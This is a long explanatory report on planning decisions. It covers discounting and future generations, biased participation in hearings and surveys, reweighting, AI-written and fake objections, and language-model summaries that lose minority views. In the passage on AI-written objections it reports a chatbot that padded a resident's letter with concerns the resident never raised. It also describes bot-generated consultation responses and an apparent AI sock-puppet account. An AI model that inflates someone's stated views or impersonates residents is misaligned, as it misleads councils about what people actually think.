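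They recommended dropping the extra test for long projects. Analysts would instead publish the benefits and costs for each period before discounting, so that people could discuss fairness between generations separately. A planning assistant could easily produce these figures, which would be more useful to a committee than a single total with the discount rate hidden in the settings.

The official February guidance also used the 1.5% rate, applying it to effects on health and life on the grounds that an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer. Freeman and Groom would drop this separate rate, convert health effects into money and raise their value by about 2% a year, which gives almost the same answer. They would treat the growing scarcity of nature similarly. If green space near the depot becomes rarer, the forecast should raise the yearly value of the park in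 option A and leave the discount rate unchanged.

These rules come from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the manual for appraising public spending, which the Treasury last revised on 28 October 2026. Government departments must follow it for proposals involving significant public money, and many English councils have adopted it for their own spending. A committee deciding a private planning application has no general duty to discount anything, so an assistant that discounts by default is applying a value judgment made for a different kind of decision.

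The discount rate is also meant for amounts of money, and an assistant should never apply it to numbers of people. At 3.5%, a thousand residents 60 years from now would count as 127, and the Treasury's reasons for discounting do not justify that. Future residents may well be richer, but a cold flat would be no warmer for them, and their lives would matter no less.

### When the decision changes who will exist

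In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit described the non-identity problem, which discounting does not resolve. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Housing affects who lives near whom, which couples meet and when they can afford children. If the council builds C instead of A, many of the people living in the town in 2090 would never have existed under A.

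Suppose the flats in C overheat badly in the summers of the 2080s, and a resident born there in 2060 complains. If the council had chosen A, this resident would not have been born. As long as the resident's life is worth living, C has not left them worse off than A would have. Many people think that a choice can be bad only if it is worse for someone. On that view the complaint fails, although building flats that overheat still looks like a mistake.

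Parfit proposed comparing how well people live, whether or not they are the same people. If the same number of people would live under either choice, the worse outcome is the one in which they are worse off than the people who would have lived under the other. This gives a council a reason to prefer flats that stay cool. The principle doesn't cover choices that change how many people live, and Parfit never found one for those cases that seemed satisfactory. Most of the 260 homes would house people who will exist whatever the council decides, but cheaper homes might also lead some couples to have more children, which would change the number.

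Others say everyone has a right to decent conditions, so a person born into a dangerous building has a complaint even if they are no worse off. Critics answer that someone glad to be alive might willingly give up that right. In *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), David Boonin accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that such choices wrong nobody.

A planning committee does not need to settle this, but the problem limits what the assistant can calculate. The Pareto test assumes that each group contains the same people under both options. That is true of the depot's owners, renters and waiting households, who all exist today, but not of the residents of 2090. For them, the assistant should describe the conditions each scheme would leave to whoever lives there, such as summer heat, flood risk, repair bills and open space.

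### Speaking for people who are absent

Surveying people who are looking for homes is the most direct way to learn what waiting households want, including how many bedrooms they need, what rent they can pay and whether they would accept a flat without parking. The difficulty is finding everyone to ask. In rural England, a parish housing survey usually goes to households already living in the parish, so it reaches residents' grown-up children more easily than people from elsewhere. A council's housing register leaves out people who don't qualify or have given up. Under the Self-build and Custom Housebuilding Act 2015, English councils must also keep a register of people who want a plot for their own home, and must permit enough plots to match that demand.

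The housing-need figure in the local plan covers far more households, including those that never write in, but it applies to a whole district. It does not show how many of them would want to live at the depot, or whether they would prefer 120 larger homes or 260 smaller ones.

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 is meant to put sustainable development at the centre of public decisions and sets seven well-being goals, as the Welsh Parliament explains in *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*. Public bodies must by law set objectives that serve these goals and take reasonable steps to achieve the objectives. An independent commissioner speaks for future generations and can review public bodies' work and make recommendations, but cannot overrule them.

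The commissioner opposed a planned motorway around Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The first minister cited its cost and environmental effects, so it is hard to know how much the Act contributed. *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) reports that a Senedd committee was disappointed with the Act's first ten years, finding slow, mixed progress and low public awareness. The committee also found that public bodies still put immediate budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking, and that the Act lacked the power to hold them to account. It wants the law reformed before the 2030 election. The Welsh experience suggests that requiring a planning assistant's reports to include a "future generations" section will not achieve much unless someone can send back a report that covers the subject too briefly.

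In 2015 the town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, was preparing a plan that ran to 2060, and it asked some residents to speak for the people of that year. Researchers put them in separate groups from the residents speaking for the present generation, according to *Future Design*, an article on the method. The groups met six times over half a year, working separately at first and then negotiating a joint plan. The present-day groups tended to treat the future as an extension of current problems, while the groups speaking for 2060 were more willing to take on slow and difficult projects.

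Since different people played the two parts, some of that contrast could have come from who was in which group. A later study in Yahaba dealt with this by having the same residents take both roles. Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of experiencing the role of imaginary future generations in decision-making*, found that the residents' perspective clearly shifted when they spoke for the future and that they reflected more on their own views. They could also hold the present and future viewpoints at the same time.

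In a laboratory experiment by Kamijo and colleagues, *Negotiating with the future* (2017), small groups chose between taking more money themselves and leaving more for the groups that came after them. When one member was assigned to speak for the later groups, 60% of groups chose to leave more, compared with 28% of groups without such a member.

These results are good evidence that the role changes how people talk and, at least in a laboratory, what they choose. They do not show that the choices match what future people will want. *Significance of emerging practices adopting “Imaginary Future Generations” (Ministry of the Future)*, an overview from the Japanese research institute RIETI, credits the method with decisions that take account of future generations' preferences, but nobody can check that until 2060. The residents of Yahaba were imagining those preferences, and a different group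 might have imagined others. The method is also slow. Six meetings are reasonable for a plan that will last decades, but few councils could hold that many for each application.

### A form for the assistant to fill in

The assistant can keep the results in a short table and attach it to every assessment. For the depot it might begin like this:

| Party | Size | How the council knows its interest | Who speaks for it |
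|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby owners | 300 households | Comments; model of lost sunlight | Themselves; residents' association |
| Nearby renters | 200 households | A few comments; local rent data | Themselves |
| Waiting households | 400 households | Survey of the housing register; need figure in the local plan | Nobody yet |
| Developer | One company | Financial appraisal | Its planning consultant |
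| Later residents | Unknown; differs by scheme | Forecasts of heat, flood risk, upkeep and open space | Nobody yet |

Software can draft the first three columns from documents the council already holds. An officer has to complete the last column, because only a person or organisation can agree to speak for someone. If the assistant has no evidence about a party, it should leave the cell blank and flag it, since a plausible guess would look like a finding. Where the last column reads "nobody yet", the council can ask a housing charity to comment, pay for an advocate or name an officer to write that party's case. It should do this before the officer drafts a recommendation, so that the case can influence the draft.

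## Collecting preferences and correcting for who took part

A council can use a list of affected parties to identify whose views it needs. But the views it receives come mostly from people who chose to write or speak, and these people often differ from the others on the list. If a planning assistant simply counts submissions, its figure will be exact but will describe only the people who took part.

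The number of objections should matter little in law, but according to RICS Land Journal, a magazine for surveyors, it carries significant political weight with councillors even when the letters contain little argument.

### Who speaks at planning meetings

Massachusetts law requires public bodies to keep detailed minutes, and most cities and towns around Boston record the name and address of everyone who speaks. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2018), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, used the minutes of 97 of these cities and towns to study planning and zoning hearings between 2015 and 2017 on projects of more than one home. They coded each comment as supporting, opposing or neutral, and matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter file. A larger version of the data, described in *Neighborhood Defenders* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019), has 3,327 speakers and almost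 the same split of opinion.

In the 2018 version, 63% of comments opposed the project, about 15% supported it and the rest were neutral. The speakers differed from other voters in several ways, though not in party affiliation.

| | Speakers | Other voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Years registered at current address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Women | 43% | 51% |
| Share of recent elections voted in | 50% | 27% |
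| Registered Democrats | 32% | 32% |

The voter file does not record who owns a home, so the researchers checked property deeds for the 85 people who spoke in the town of Arlington. Renters made up 39% of the town but 22% of the speakers. In the later data, only one of the 42 speakers in Lawrence had a Latino surname, although the city is 75% Latino.

Einstein and colleagues checked whether the speakers' opinions were unusual too by comparing them with votes in a 2010 referendum on a state law that lets developers of partly affordable housing bypass local zoning. In the places they studied, 56% of voters chose to keep the law, about 40 percentage points more than the share of comments supporting new homes. Even in Cambridge, where 80% voted to keep it, only 40% of comments supported new homes.

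Part of that gap probably arises because a voter can support affordable housing across the state and still object to a particular building next door, as the researchers expected. Some of the gap would therefore have remained even if every voter in town had come to the hearing. The comparison is strong evidence that hearings are a poor measure of support for housing in general, but weaker evidence of how all the town's voters would have judged each project.

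The researchers say the pattern arises because a few neighbours bear most of the burden, while the benefits are spread thinly and some of the people who would move in don't live in the town yet. Many Massachusetts towns also mail hearing notices to neighbouring property owners but not to their tenants.

The comments can change what gets built. In Cambridge, a developer wanted to turn an abandoned warehouse into four homes. Neighbours objected, and the board asked for studies of parking and ground conditions. Three months later, the developer proposed three homes instead, with twice as many parking spaces per home. In Worcester, a developer cut a proposal from 36 homes to 24, then withdrew it when the opposition continued. The average effect of hearings cannot be estimated from these cases, because every town in the state is under the same law and there is no comparison group without hearings.

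### What a one-sided meeting can still reveal

Cuttner, Hübert and Montagnes (2024), in *The Public Meeting Paradox*, argue that a hearing dominated by opponents can lead to more housing than no hearing. They base this on a mathematical model and use no data on real meetings. In the model, a developer chooses the size of a project, and any neighbour can respond by suing. Some neighbours are strong opponents who would sue over a medium-sized project, while others would sue only over a large one. The developer doesn't know which kind live nearby.

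Suppose ten neighbours live around a site, and each independently has a 5% chance of being a strong opponent. Nobody would sue over 60 homes, and only a strong opponent would sue over 100. The chance that no strong opponent lives there is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. If a lawsuit would be expensive enough, a developer who knows only these odds will build 60. Now suppose there is a public meeting that every strong opponent would attend. The developer can build 100 homes if none appears and 60 otherwise, so the average project has 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84 homes.

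Supporters make the meeting less useful to this developer, because they will not sue and may drown out the people who might. Recruiting a more representative audience, the usual remedy, would therefore remove some of the meeting's benefit to the developer.

Cuttner and colleagues acknowledge most of the argument's important limits. In their model the board cannot refuse a project, no supporters attend, and neighbours do not use the meeting to organise a joint lawsuit. The Worcester board's hostility helped end a project, which could not happen in the model. The threat of a lawsuit may also be weaker in England, where objectors can ask a court only whether a decision was lawful.

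Still, the model and the Boston data are compatible. A hearing can show who objects most and what would satisfy them, even if it is a poor measure of what share of people are in favour. A council that wants both kinds of information can keep its hearings open to anyone and measure opinion with a separate survey. Its assistant can then use the hearing to list problems with the scheme, such as a basement that already floods, without reporting a percentage in favour.

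### Mapping where people disagree

In participatory mapping, people comment on particular places, so the results can include details that a vote for or against a scheme would miss. In the town with the depot, the council might put a map online with two sets of markers. One set would record values, such as "children play here" or "I enjoy this view", and the other preferences, such as "more homes here" or "no new homes here". Residents would place the markers and answer a few questions about themselves, including roughly where they live and whether they rent. An analyst would then lay a grid over the map and count the markers of each kind in each square.

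The choice of map markers favours some people before anyone takes part. If the options include quiet, wildlife and views but not "I would like to live here", households waiting for a home will have little to put on the map.

In *Methods for identifying land use conflict potential using participatory mapping* (2014), Greg Brown and Christopher Raymond turned such counts into indices of likely conflict and tried them in the Lower Hunter region of New South Wales, Australia. The reasoning is that a dispute is more likely where people want different things and also care about the place. A simplified index could multiply a measure of disagreement by a measure of importance:

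conflict score = (smaller preference count / larger preference count) × number of value markers

The fraction is 1 when the two sides are equal and close to 0 when nearly everyone agrees. The counts below are fictional.

| Place | More homes | No new homes | Value markers | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, residents' markers only | 5 | 40 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Depot, after adding 25 "more homes" markers from waiting households | 30 | 40 | 20 | 15 |
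| Riverside meadow | 2 | 40 | 60 | 3 |

When only residents place markers, the depot scores slightly lower than the meadow and looks like a place where people agree. Adding the waiting households' markers raises the depot's score sixfold. A low score may therefore mean that one side of the conflict never saw the map. An assistant should show the score together with who placed the markers, and count people as well as markers, since one resident can place thirty.

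How organisers recruit people also changes the map. In *Which "public"?* (2014), Greg Brown, Maggi Kelly and Debra Whitall compared volunteers with a random sample of households in a mapping exercise for US national forests. The volunteers leaned towards protecting the forests, while the random households put more emphasis on using them, including for their resources. A forest manager who had heard only from volunteers would have overestimated the public's support for protection. This bias differs from the one at Boston hearings, but it has a similar cause, because people who feel strongly are more willing to take part.

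Where people live also affects what they map. In an earlier study around the Chugach National Forest in Alaska, *Testing a place-based theory for environmental evaluation* (2002), Brown, Patrick Reed and Charles Harris found that people tended to mark valued places close to their own communities. People know and use the places near home, so a cluster of markers may show where the participants live as much as which land is valuable. For the depot, an analyst could compare the map with the participants' home areas, or draw separate maps for people who live nearby and people who do not. Waiting households from another district may have no favourite path there to mark, even though a home on the site would matter a great deal to them, so the analyst needs to ask them about homes as well as give them a map.

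Inviting a random sample of addresses makes the invitation list more representative, but people can still ignore the letter. If owners reply more often than renters, the results will still overrepresent owners.

### Reweighting the depot responses

Reweighting corrects for uneven participation by making each response from an under-represented group count for more. The weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the responses.

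Suppose the council asks whether people favour building at least 120 homes on the depot site, and 100 households respond. All these figures are fictional.

| Group | Responses | In favour | Share of resident households | Weight per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 80 | 25% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Renters | 20 | 70% | 40% | 2 |

Twenty owners and 14 renters are in favour, so the raw figure is 34%. After weighting, the owners contribute 20 × 0.75 = 15 and the renters 14 × 2 = 28, which gives 43%.

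Neither figure includes the 400 waiting households. None of them responded, so weighting the responses cannot account for their views. Suppose the council surveys them separately and finds 90% in favour. Among all 900 households, support is then (300 × 25% + 200 × 70% + 400 × 90%) / 900, or 64%.

The first correction is mainly statistical. Everyone agrees that renters live in the area, and too few of them responded. The second changes the question from what residents want to what affected households want, which requires a judgment about whether outsiders should count. It also moves support from below half to above half. An assistant that reported only "64% in favour" would hide that judgment, so it should report all three figures and state whom each one describes.

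### What reweighting cannot repair

The method assumes that the people who replied are like the others in their group. With 80 replies from 300 owner households, 220 did not reply. If half of those 220 favour at least 120 homes, true support is 43% rather than 25% among owners, and 54% rather than 43% among all residents. The council cannot tell from the 100 responses whether this is the case. It would have to follow up with some of the households that did not reply, by telephone or at the door, and check whether their answers differ.

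Weighting by the wrong characteristic can make the error worse. Speakers at the Boston hearings were older and more often male than other voters, but neither age nor sex clearly predicted opposition to a project in the analysis by Einstein and colleagues. Women were somewhat less likely than men to speak in support, and so were people who seldom voted. Both groups were under-represented, so giving them more weight would have made the sample look more opposed to housing, further from the referendum result. Weighting by whether people owned or rented their homes would have been better, since their later data linked owning a home with opposition.

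Small groups are also a problem. Even if the 20 renters were a random sample, the usual margin of error on their 70% would be about 20 percentage points either way, and each renter now counts more than twice as much as an owner. Statisticians measure the loss of precision from weighting by an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 100² / (80 × 0.75² + 20 × 2²) = 80. The weighted result is therefore about as precise as one from 80 equally weighted responses, and most of its error comes from the renters.

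Weighting the responses cannot recover information that the question didn't collect. "At least 120 homes" covers both option B, with 120 homes, and option C, with 260. On average, renters score B at 65 and C at 50, so a renter who answered yes may well prefer B. A yes also doesn't show how strongly someone feels or how much they would gain. The 64% figure is therefore not evidence that most affected households want C.

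Reweighting also makes some kinds of fraud more effective. Suppose someone sends ten fake responses opposing the homes and claims each time to be a renter. The council now has 30 apparent renters, 14 of them in favour, and weighted support among residents falls from 43% to 34%. If the same ten fakes had claimed to be owners, support would have fallen only to 41%. Anyone who knows which group is under-represented can gain influence by impersonating its members, and AI has made convincing impersonations easy to produce.

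### Objections written with AI

By November 2025, residents were using AI to scan planning documents, look for policy breaches and write objections, according to Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2025). Objector, a £45 service, also ranks a user's possible objections by likely impact and produces reports and videos, according to Out-Law News. A competitor, PlanningObjection.com, charges £99 for a letter and uses the slogan "stop moaning and take action", according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*. Hannah George, a co-founder of Objector, says the service "levels the playing field" for residents.

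Some AI-assisted submissions are hard for councils to handle. Peters, in *Drowning in AI tide*, reports that a confirmed AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one application in Manchester. At three minutes each, reading them would take an officer about 79 hours, or two working weeks. *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, a commentary from the development industry, describes one resident in the Midlands who sent more than 500 apparently AI-generated emails about a single housing scheme. They included an error-filled 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement.

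The same commentary describes a resident who objected to 160 homes and accidentally sent the council their whole conversation with ChatGPT. After it had drafted a letter about their concerns, the resident asked whether it could add anything else. Its reply added four subjects that the resident had not raised: heritage, flooding, the identity of the community and the combined effect of successive developments. If the letter had arrived without the conversation, an assistant summarising it would have reported six or seven concerns from someone who had perhaps two or three. Some of the additions could still have been valid planning points that the council would have to consider, but the letter would have been misleading evidence of what residents care about.

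Newport City Council in Wales described a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing" (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). The chief executive of Lawyers in Local Government told Peters that people were using AI "indiscriminately" and that councils were trying to catch up.

AI's contribution to the increase is less certain. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or other reputable sources linked a surge in demand to AI, including consultations on local plans in England. In 87% of the cases, people used AI only to write text and did everything else themselves, so autonomous software was not yet submitting comments on any visible scale. More cases involved longer or more complicated submissions than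 involved a larger number of submissions.

Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how much AI contributed, because demand has many causes and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. They also included a case only if somebody had publicly blamed AI, so they probably missed others. They judged the strain so far to be moderate. Some of the increases in Peters are modest too. For example, requests for information to Telford & Wrekin Council rose by 6% in a year.

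### Fake participants

A real resident who uses AI to write a letter still has an interest in the site, unlike a fake person whose letter may look the same.

In Cardiff, a developer wants to build a data centre on a park-and-ride site, and more than 3,000 people have objected. In *An AI sock puppet might be Cardiff data centre’s only supporter*, Gogarty (2026) investigated a Facebook account named Tomos Owen that had begun praising the scheme in a local group. The account was days old, most of its friends appeared to be bots, and an image detector flagged its profile picture as AI-generated. The developer's public relations firm denied any connection to the account, and nobody has established who ran it.

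The posts appeared on Facebook, and there is no evidence that the account submitted a comment to the council. The council's own list had two supporting comments, one of which seems to have been an objection filed in the wrong place. Its planning officers recommended approval despite the count of 3,000 to two.

A London case shows that complaints from fake residents can reach an official hearing. When Westminster City Council reviewed the licence of Heaven, a nightclub, it received many AI-generated complaints and a petition by encrypted email, according to 11KBW's *Heaven nightclub*. This was a licensing case, but councillors had to judge letters from supposed neighbours, as they do in planning cases. They heard evidence on whether the writers existed and whether the complaints were true, and then disregarded the complaints. In April 2026 a businessman, Aldo d'Aponte, pleaded guilty to making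 a false statement in two of the emails. Kolvin, the barrister who investigated the letters, writes that this was the first conviction for that offence. The court gave d'Aponte a 12-month conditional discharge and ordered him to pay £85 and a £26 surcharge, according to Murray, in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist*. That penalty may be too small to deter someone with a valuable building at stake.

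Simple questionnaires are also vulnerable. In 2023 the UK government consulted the public on restricting disposable vapes and received 118,756 responses. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) reports, citing a University of Edinburgh study, that the health department identified 76% of them as fraudulent. Most of the fraudulent responses came from bots that answered the multiple-choice questions. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans. If none of the fraudulent responses supported them, support in the raw data would have been about 19%.

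### Easier access or fewer submissions

Councils and other public bodies have started to change their rules for complaints and appeals. Ceredigion County Council in Wales has revised its complaints policy to deal with AI-generated complaints (Wallace, 2026, *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*). Some English councils are considering word limits or asking residents to explain a problem aloud. The Irish body that hears appeals over environmental information stopped accepting them by email in April 2026 and now takes them only by post or through a web form (TheStory.ie, 2026, *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email*).

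The Irish staff disagreed about whether this would help. One pointed out that people could paste AI-generated text into the form. Another thought the form would at least help staff find the actual complaint faster, because some appeals were so long that staff might miss something. A third worried about accessibility and the body's duties under equality law.

Schmitz and colleagues found that fees, caps on submissions and in-person appointments are quick to introduce and have usually worked in earlier surges, but they deter poorer people and those with few digital skills the most. Renters already speak less often than owners at planning hearings, and a £20 charge for objecting would probably widen the gap. By contrast, AI can help people who write poor English, have a disability or work nights to make points that a planning officer can use.

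AI may not have made participation more equal, because making letters easier to write doesn't help households waiting for housing if they never hear of the application. Peters notes that someone could now have AI scan every planning notice within three miles of home and object to all of them. The same software, which a council could offer for free, could tell households on the housing register about new homes proposed near their work and help them comment. This would do more for representation than another objection service.

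Murray suggests relying less on written submissions and more on meeting people in person, for instance in citizens' assemblies. Organisers can choose an assembly's members by lottery and balance them by age and housing tenure. An ordinary evening meeting would keep out bots but attract the older, home-owning audience that Einstein and colleagues found.

Another proposal is to make people take responsibility for what they send. In guidance in place since 2024, the Planning Inspectorate tells participants in its cases to disclose any use of AI, state what they used it for and accept responsibility for the facts. *How AI is slowing down the planning system* recommends that the government extend these rules to all planning applications and introduce word limits. A reader commenting on the article said that labelling each AI-written passage is impractical when someone drafts a document with AI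 over several sessions, and proposed a single short declaration instead. That seems better for residents too, because a detailed form would put off honest people without stopping dishonest ones.

Structured forms take less time to read than letters, but they make the use of AI harder to detect. Officers often recognise AI from the style or length of a letter, and ticked boxes don't show either. A council that replaces letters with multiple-choice questions therefore needs a better way to check identity. It could confirm each person's email and postal address and allow each person one current submission, which they could update. The check must accept addresses outside the district, or it will exclude many households waiting for housing, and people without email should be able to use the post or telephone.

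For the depot, the council could leave written comments open and free, ask for a summary of up to 300 words, and allow attachments for longer evidence. Officers would read the comments for facts and reasons, and the assistant would group repeated points without giving them extra weight. To estimate support, the council would survey a random sample of nearby addresses and a separate sample from the housing register, using questions that distinguish B from C. It would report the survey percentages separately from the number of letters, and state how many people it invited from each group and how many replied.

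## Using language models to summarise or simulate public opinion

Most councillors will read a summary of the several hundred letters about the depot, not the letters themselves. A language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, can write that summary in minutes. It can also simulate the views of residents who never wrote in. Simulating views needs much stronger evidence than summarising them, because a summary at least starts from what real people wrote.

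### How a summary loses a minority view

Most summarising tools work in four steps. They split each submission into separate points, group similar points into themes, count the submissions that raise each theme, and write up the result. Suppose 200 people comment on option C, and one is a renter who uses a wheelchair. The renter welcomes the new homes, provided that the access road does not cut off the only step-free path to the health centre. (The letters here and their numbers are fictional.)

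Splitting the letter into "supports new homes" and "concerned about access" loses the condition that joined them. Grouping then puts the second point under "transport and access" with 60 complaints about traffic and parking, so the theme has a count of 61 and the path has no separate figure. If the tool had kept the path as its own theme, a rule that drops themes with fewer than five mentions would have removed it. The finished sentence might read "Many residents raised transport and access", which is accurate, but the committee would not learn about the path, even though the council has a legal duty to consider how its decisions affect disabled people.

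An officer working by hand could make any of these mistakes, but software repeats the same mistake across thousands of letters. Nobody reading the final paragraph can tell at which step the path was left out.

### The UK government's Consult tool

The best-documented British example is Consult, which civil servants built for national consultations rather than planning applications. According to DSIT's *Consult*, the tool first classifies each response by whether it agrees with the proposal. It then suggests topics, merges those with nearly the same meaning, rewords any that imply a stance so that they are neutral, and assigns them to the responses. Officials can add, edit or remove topics before the tool assigns them, according to the UK government's evaluation report.

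Neutral wording makes the themes tidier but hides disagreement. "The block is too tall" and "the height is fine" both become "building height". A chart of themes would show how many people mentioned height, but not which side they took, unless it also included the results of the first step.

French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. It scored 0.76 out of 1 on a measure called F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that reviewers accepted, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the tool found:

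F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The tool and the reviewers ranked the themes in almost the same order. Reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

These are good results for finding out what most people talked about, but they are weak evidence of how well a tool detects rare points. Suppose a consultation produces 400 mentions of traffic, 250 of height and 10 of step-free access, and a tool labels everything correctly except that it misses 8 of the 10. The ranking of topics stays the same, and F1 falls only from 1 to 0.994.

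Officials later used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. It sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the output, according to Think Digital Partners' *government built ai consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). The checking time averages about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts cannot have read them all. The tool's sorting matched that of human analysts 83% of the time, compared with 55% between two human teams sorting by hand.

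That comparison would make the tool look better than it is if the analysts saw its labels before choosing their own. People tend to accept a reasonable suggestion, whereas two teams working separately have no shared starting point. The Department for Transport says that it and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, evaluated a similar tool with both a blind test against analysts' own work and a live pilot in which reviewers corrected the tool's first attempt. A council choosing a tool should ask for the blind result, with separate figures for rare themes.

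Those figures will matter more as people do less of the checking themselves. The UK government has announced that it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response, although they will still review the themes and how the tool sorted responses into them.

### DeliberationBank and the minority gap

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the largest test of whether summaries neglect unusual views. Its researchers asked Americans ten questions, five two-sided and five open-ended, on subjects such as health care, tariffs and tipping. Three hundred people answered each question, and the resulting 3,000 opinions form part of a dataset called DeliberationBank.

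Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions, and a new group of people supplied 4,500 sets of ratings. Each rater first wrote their own view on the question. They then scored a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected that view, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

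The researchers next asked language models to do the same rating. The correlation between the models' scores and people's scores never exceeded 0.4, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Asking one model to check another's summary is cheap and common, but on this evidence it is a poor substitute for asking people. A smaller model that the researchers trained on the human ratings did better, with a correlation of about 0.48.

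They used this trained judge to score 18 models. Overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries represented those who said yes less well than the rest, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in meaning, such as the argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Across all ten original questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the others, while randomly chosen groups of the same size scored about 0.001 lower.

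The ratio looks large mainly because the random gap is close to zero. A difference of 0.036 is less than four points on a 100-point scale. The trained judge that produced the scores also agrees only moderately with people and may give lower scores to unusual wording. Still, the gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, from very small ones to GPT-5, so choosing a stronger model from that generation would not have closed it. Newer models may do better, but a council should test that before relying on it.

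The two methods also picked out mostly different people, with an overlap below 10%. Someone can feel alone in holding a common view, or make a rare argument without realising it. A council that checks only whether a summary covers known minority groups could therefore miss the wheelchair user's point about a particular path.

A short summary cannot give a view held by three people as much room as one held by two hundred. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the summary.

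### Two repairs

One way to summarise conflicting opinions more faithfully is to combine them in a separate step, before a language model writes the summary. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) used a model to break each document into beliefs, each consisting of a subject and a verdict. A formula then combined the beliefs, and a language model wrote up the result.

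The formula selects the set of verdicts that disagrees least with all the documents together. Suppose ten people write about option C. Seven say it is too tall and three accept the height. Six say the town needs the homes and four say it doesn't.

| Combined position | Disagreements with the ten letters |
|---|---|
| Too tall, homes needed | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Too tall, homes not needed | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Height acceptable, homes needed | 7 + 4 = 11 |
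| Height acceptable, homes not needed | 7 + 6 = 13 |

The first position wins, and it keeps a tension that a careless summary might have removed. But when the formula adds up disagreements, as here, it always picks the majority verdict on each subject, so the result leaves out the three people who accept the height. A council should therefore stop one step earlier and give the writing model the full list of beliefs, with the number of letters on each side.

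Aghaebe and colleagues tested their method on film reviews, with a language model scoring the summaries from 1 to 10. The method raised a small model's score for covering the main opinions from 1.5 to 6.9, and its score for showing disagreement from 1.2 to 6.4, compared with asking the model to merge the reviews itself. For a larger model, Qwen3-14B, coverage barely changed, from 7.2 to 7.1. The researchers also read the summaries of 50 films and saw a similar pattern. This check matters because model judges matched people poorly in DeliberationBank. A council with a strong model can expect little improvement in the prose. The main benefit would be a list of beliefs that an officer can check against the letters.

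The other repair gives the writing model the frequency of each opinion. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told models to count the positive and negative reviews and then write a summary that reflected those numbers. They measured unfairness as the difference between the mix of opinions in each summary and the mix in the reviews. When they also told GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, counting first reduced unfairness from about 30 to 26. For Llama 3-8B, a small model, unfairness rose from about 26 to 30, and in one example the model skipped the counting.

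Summaries were fairest when Huang and colleagues put the true frequencies in the prompt. This suggests that an officer could check the labels, ordinary software could count them, and the language model could receive the totals. However, the study used sets of only 8 product reviews or 30 political tweets, divided into two camps. Letters about a planning application are longer and often support one part of a scheme while opposing another.

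### Should a planning summary count heads?

Both fixes help a summary reflect the balance of opinion in the letters, but a planning committee needs valid planning reasons more than a tally. A proportional summary of the 200 comments on option C would give the step-free path 0.5 per cent of the space.

The assistant could instead list each distinct reason once, with the evidence for it and a link to the letters. For the depot, part of the list might look like this:

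| Reason | What the officer can check | Who would be affected | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access road cuts off the step-free path | Site drawings and a visit | Wheelchair users, people with prams | 1 |
| Block shades gardens in winter | Shadow study | Owners north of the site | 48 |
| House prices will fall | Nothing, because the law disregards it | Owners | 37 |

The list should follow the order of the council's policies or the layout of the site, since sorting by the last column would put the path at the bottom. Leaving a reason off such a list is an error, no matter how few people raised it. A council can test the tool by measuring what share of the distinct reasons in the letters appears on the list.

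The last column may be worth keeping because councillors answer to voters and will want to know how many people objected, which they can usually find out from the council's website. Repetition can also be evidence. A drainage engineer learns more from fifteen people separately describing floods on different dates than from one report. Copies of a template add no such evidence, and they are harder to recognise when AI writes the letters.

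The number of people who wrote about a proposal also differs from the number it would affect. A shadow study can count the gardens that would lose winter sun, including those of people who never commented. That count belongs in the committee's assessment, while the number of letters is mainly useful for tracing and checking the summary. A council choosing a broad strategy for its local plan has more reason to ask how common a view is, and it can use a survey to find out.

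### Simulated residents

If renters and households waiting for housing have submitted almost no comments, there will be little from them to summarise. Several research teams have tried to fill such gaps with simulated residents, each a language model instructed to respond as a person of a certain age, family type and address.

Zhou and Jin (2024), in *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, created 1,000 of them for each of two districts of Beijing. The system works as follows:

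1. A simulated planner studies a map and assigns a use, such as a school, clinic or park, to each of 42 vacant areas.
2. Each simulated resident has a profile based on census data and information about the land within 500 metres of its home. It lists the uses it needs most.
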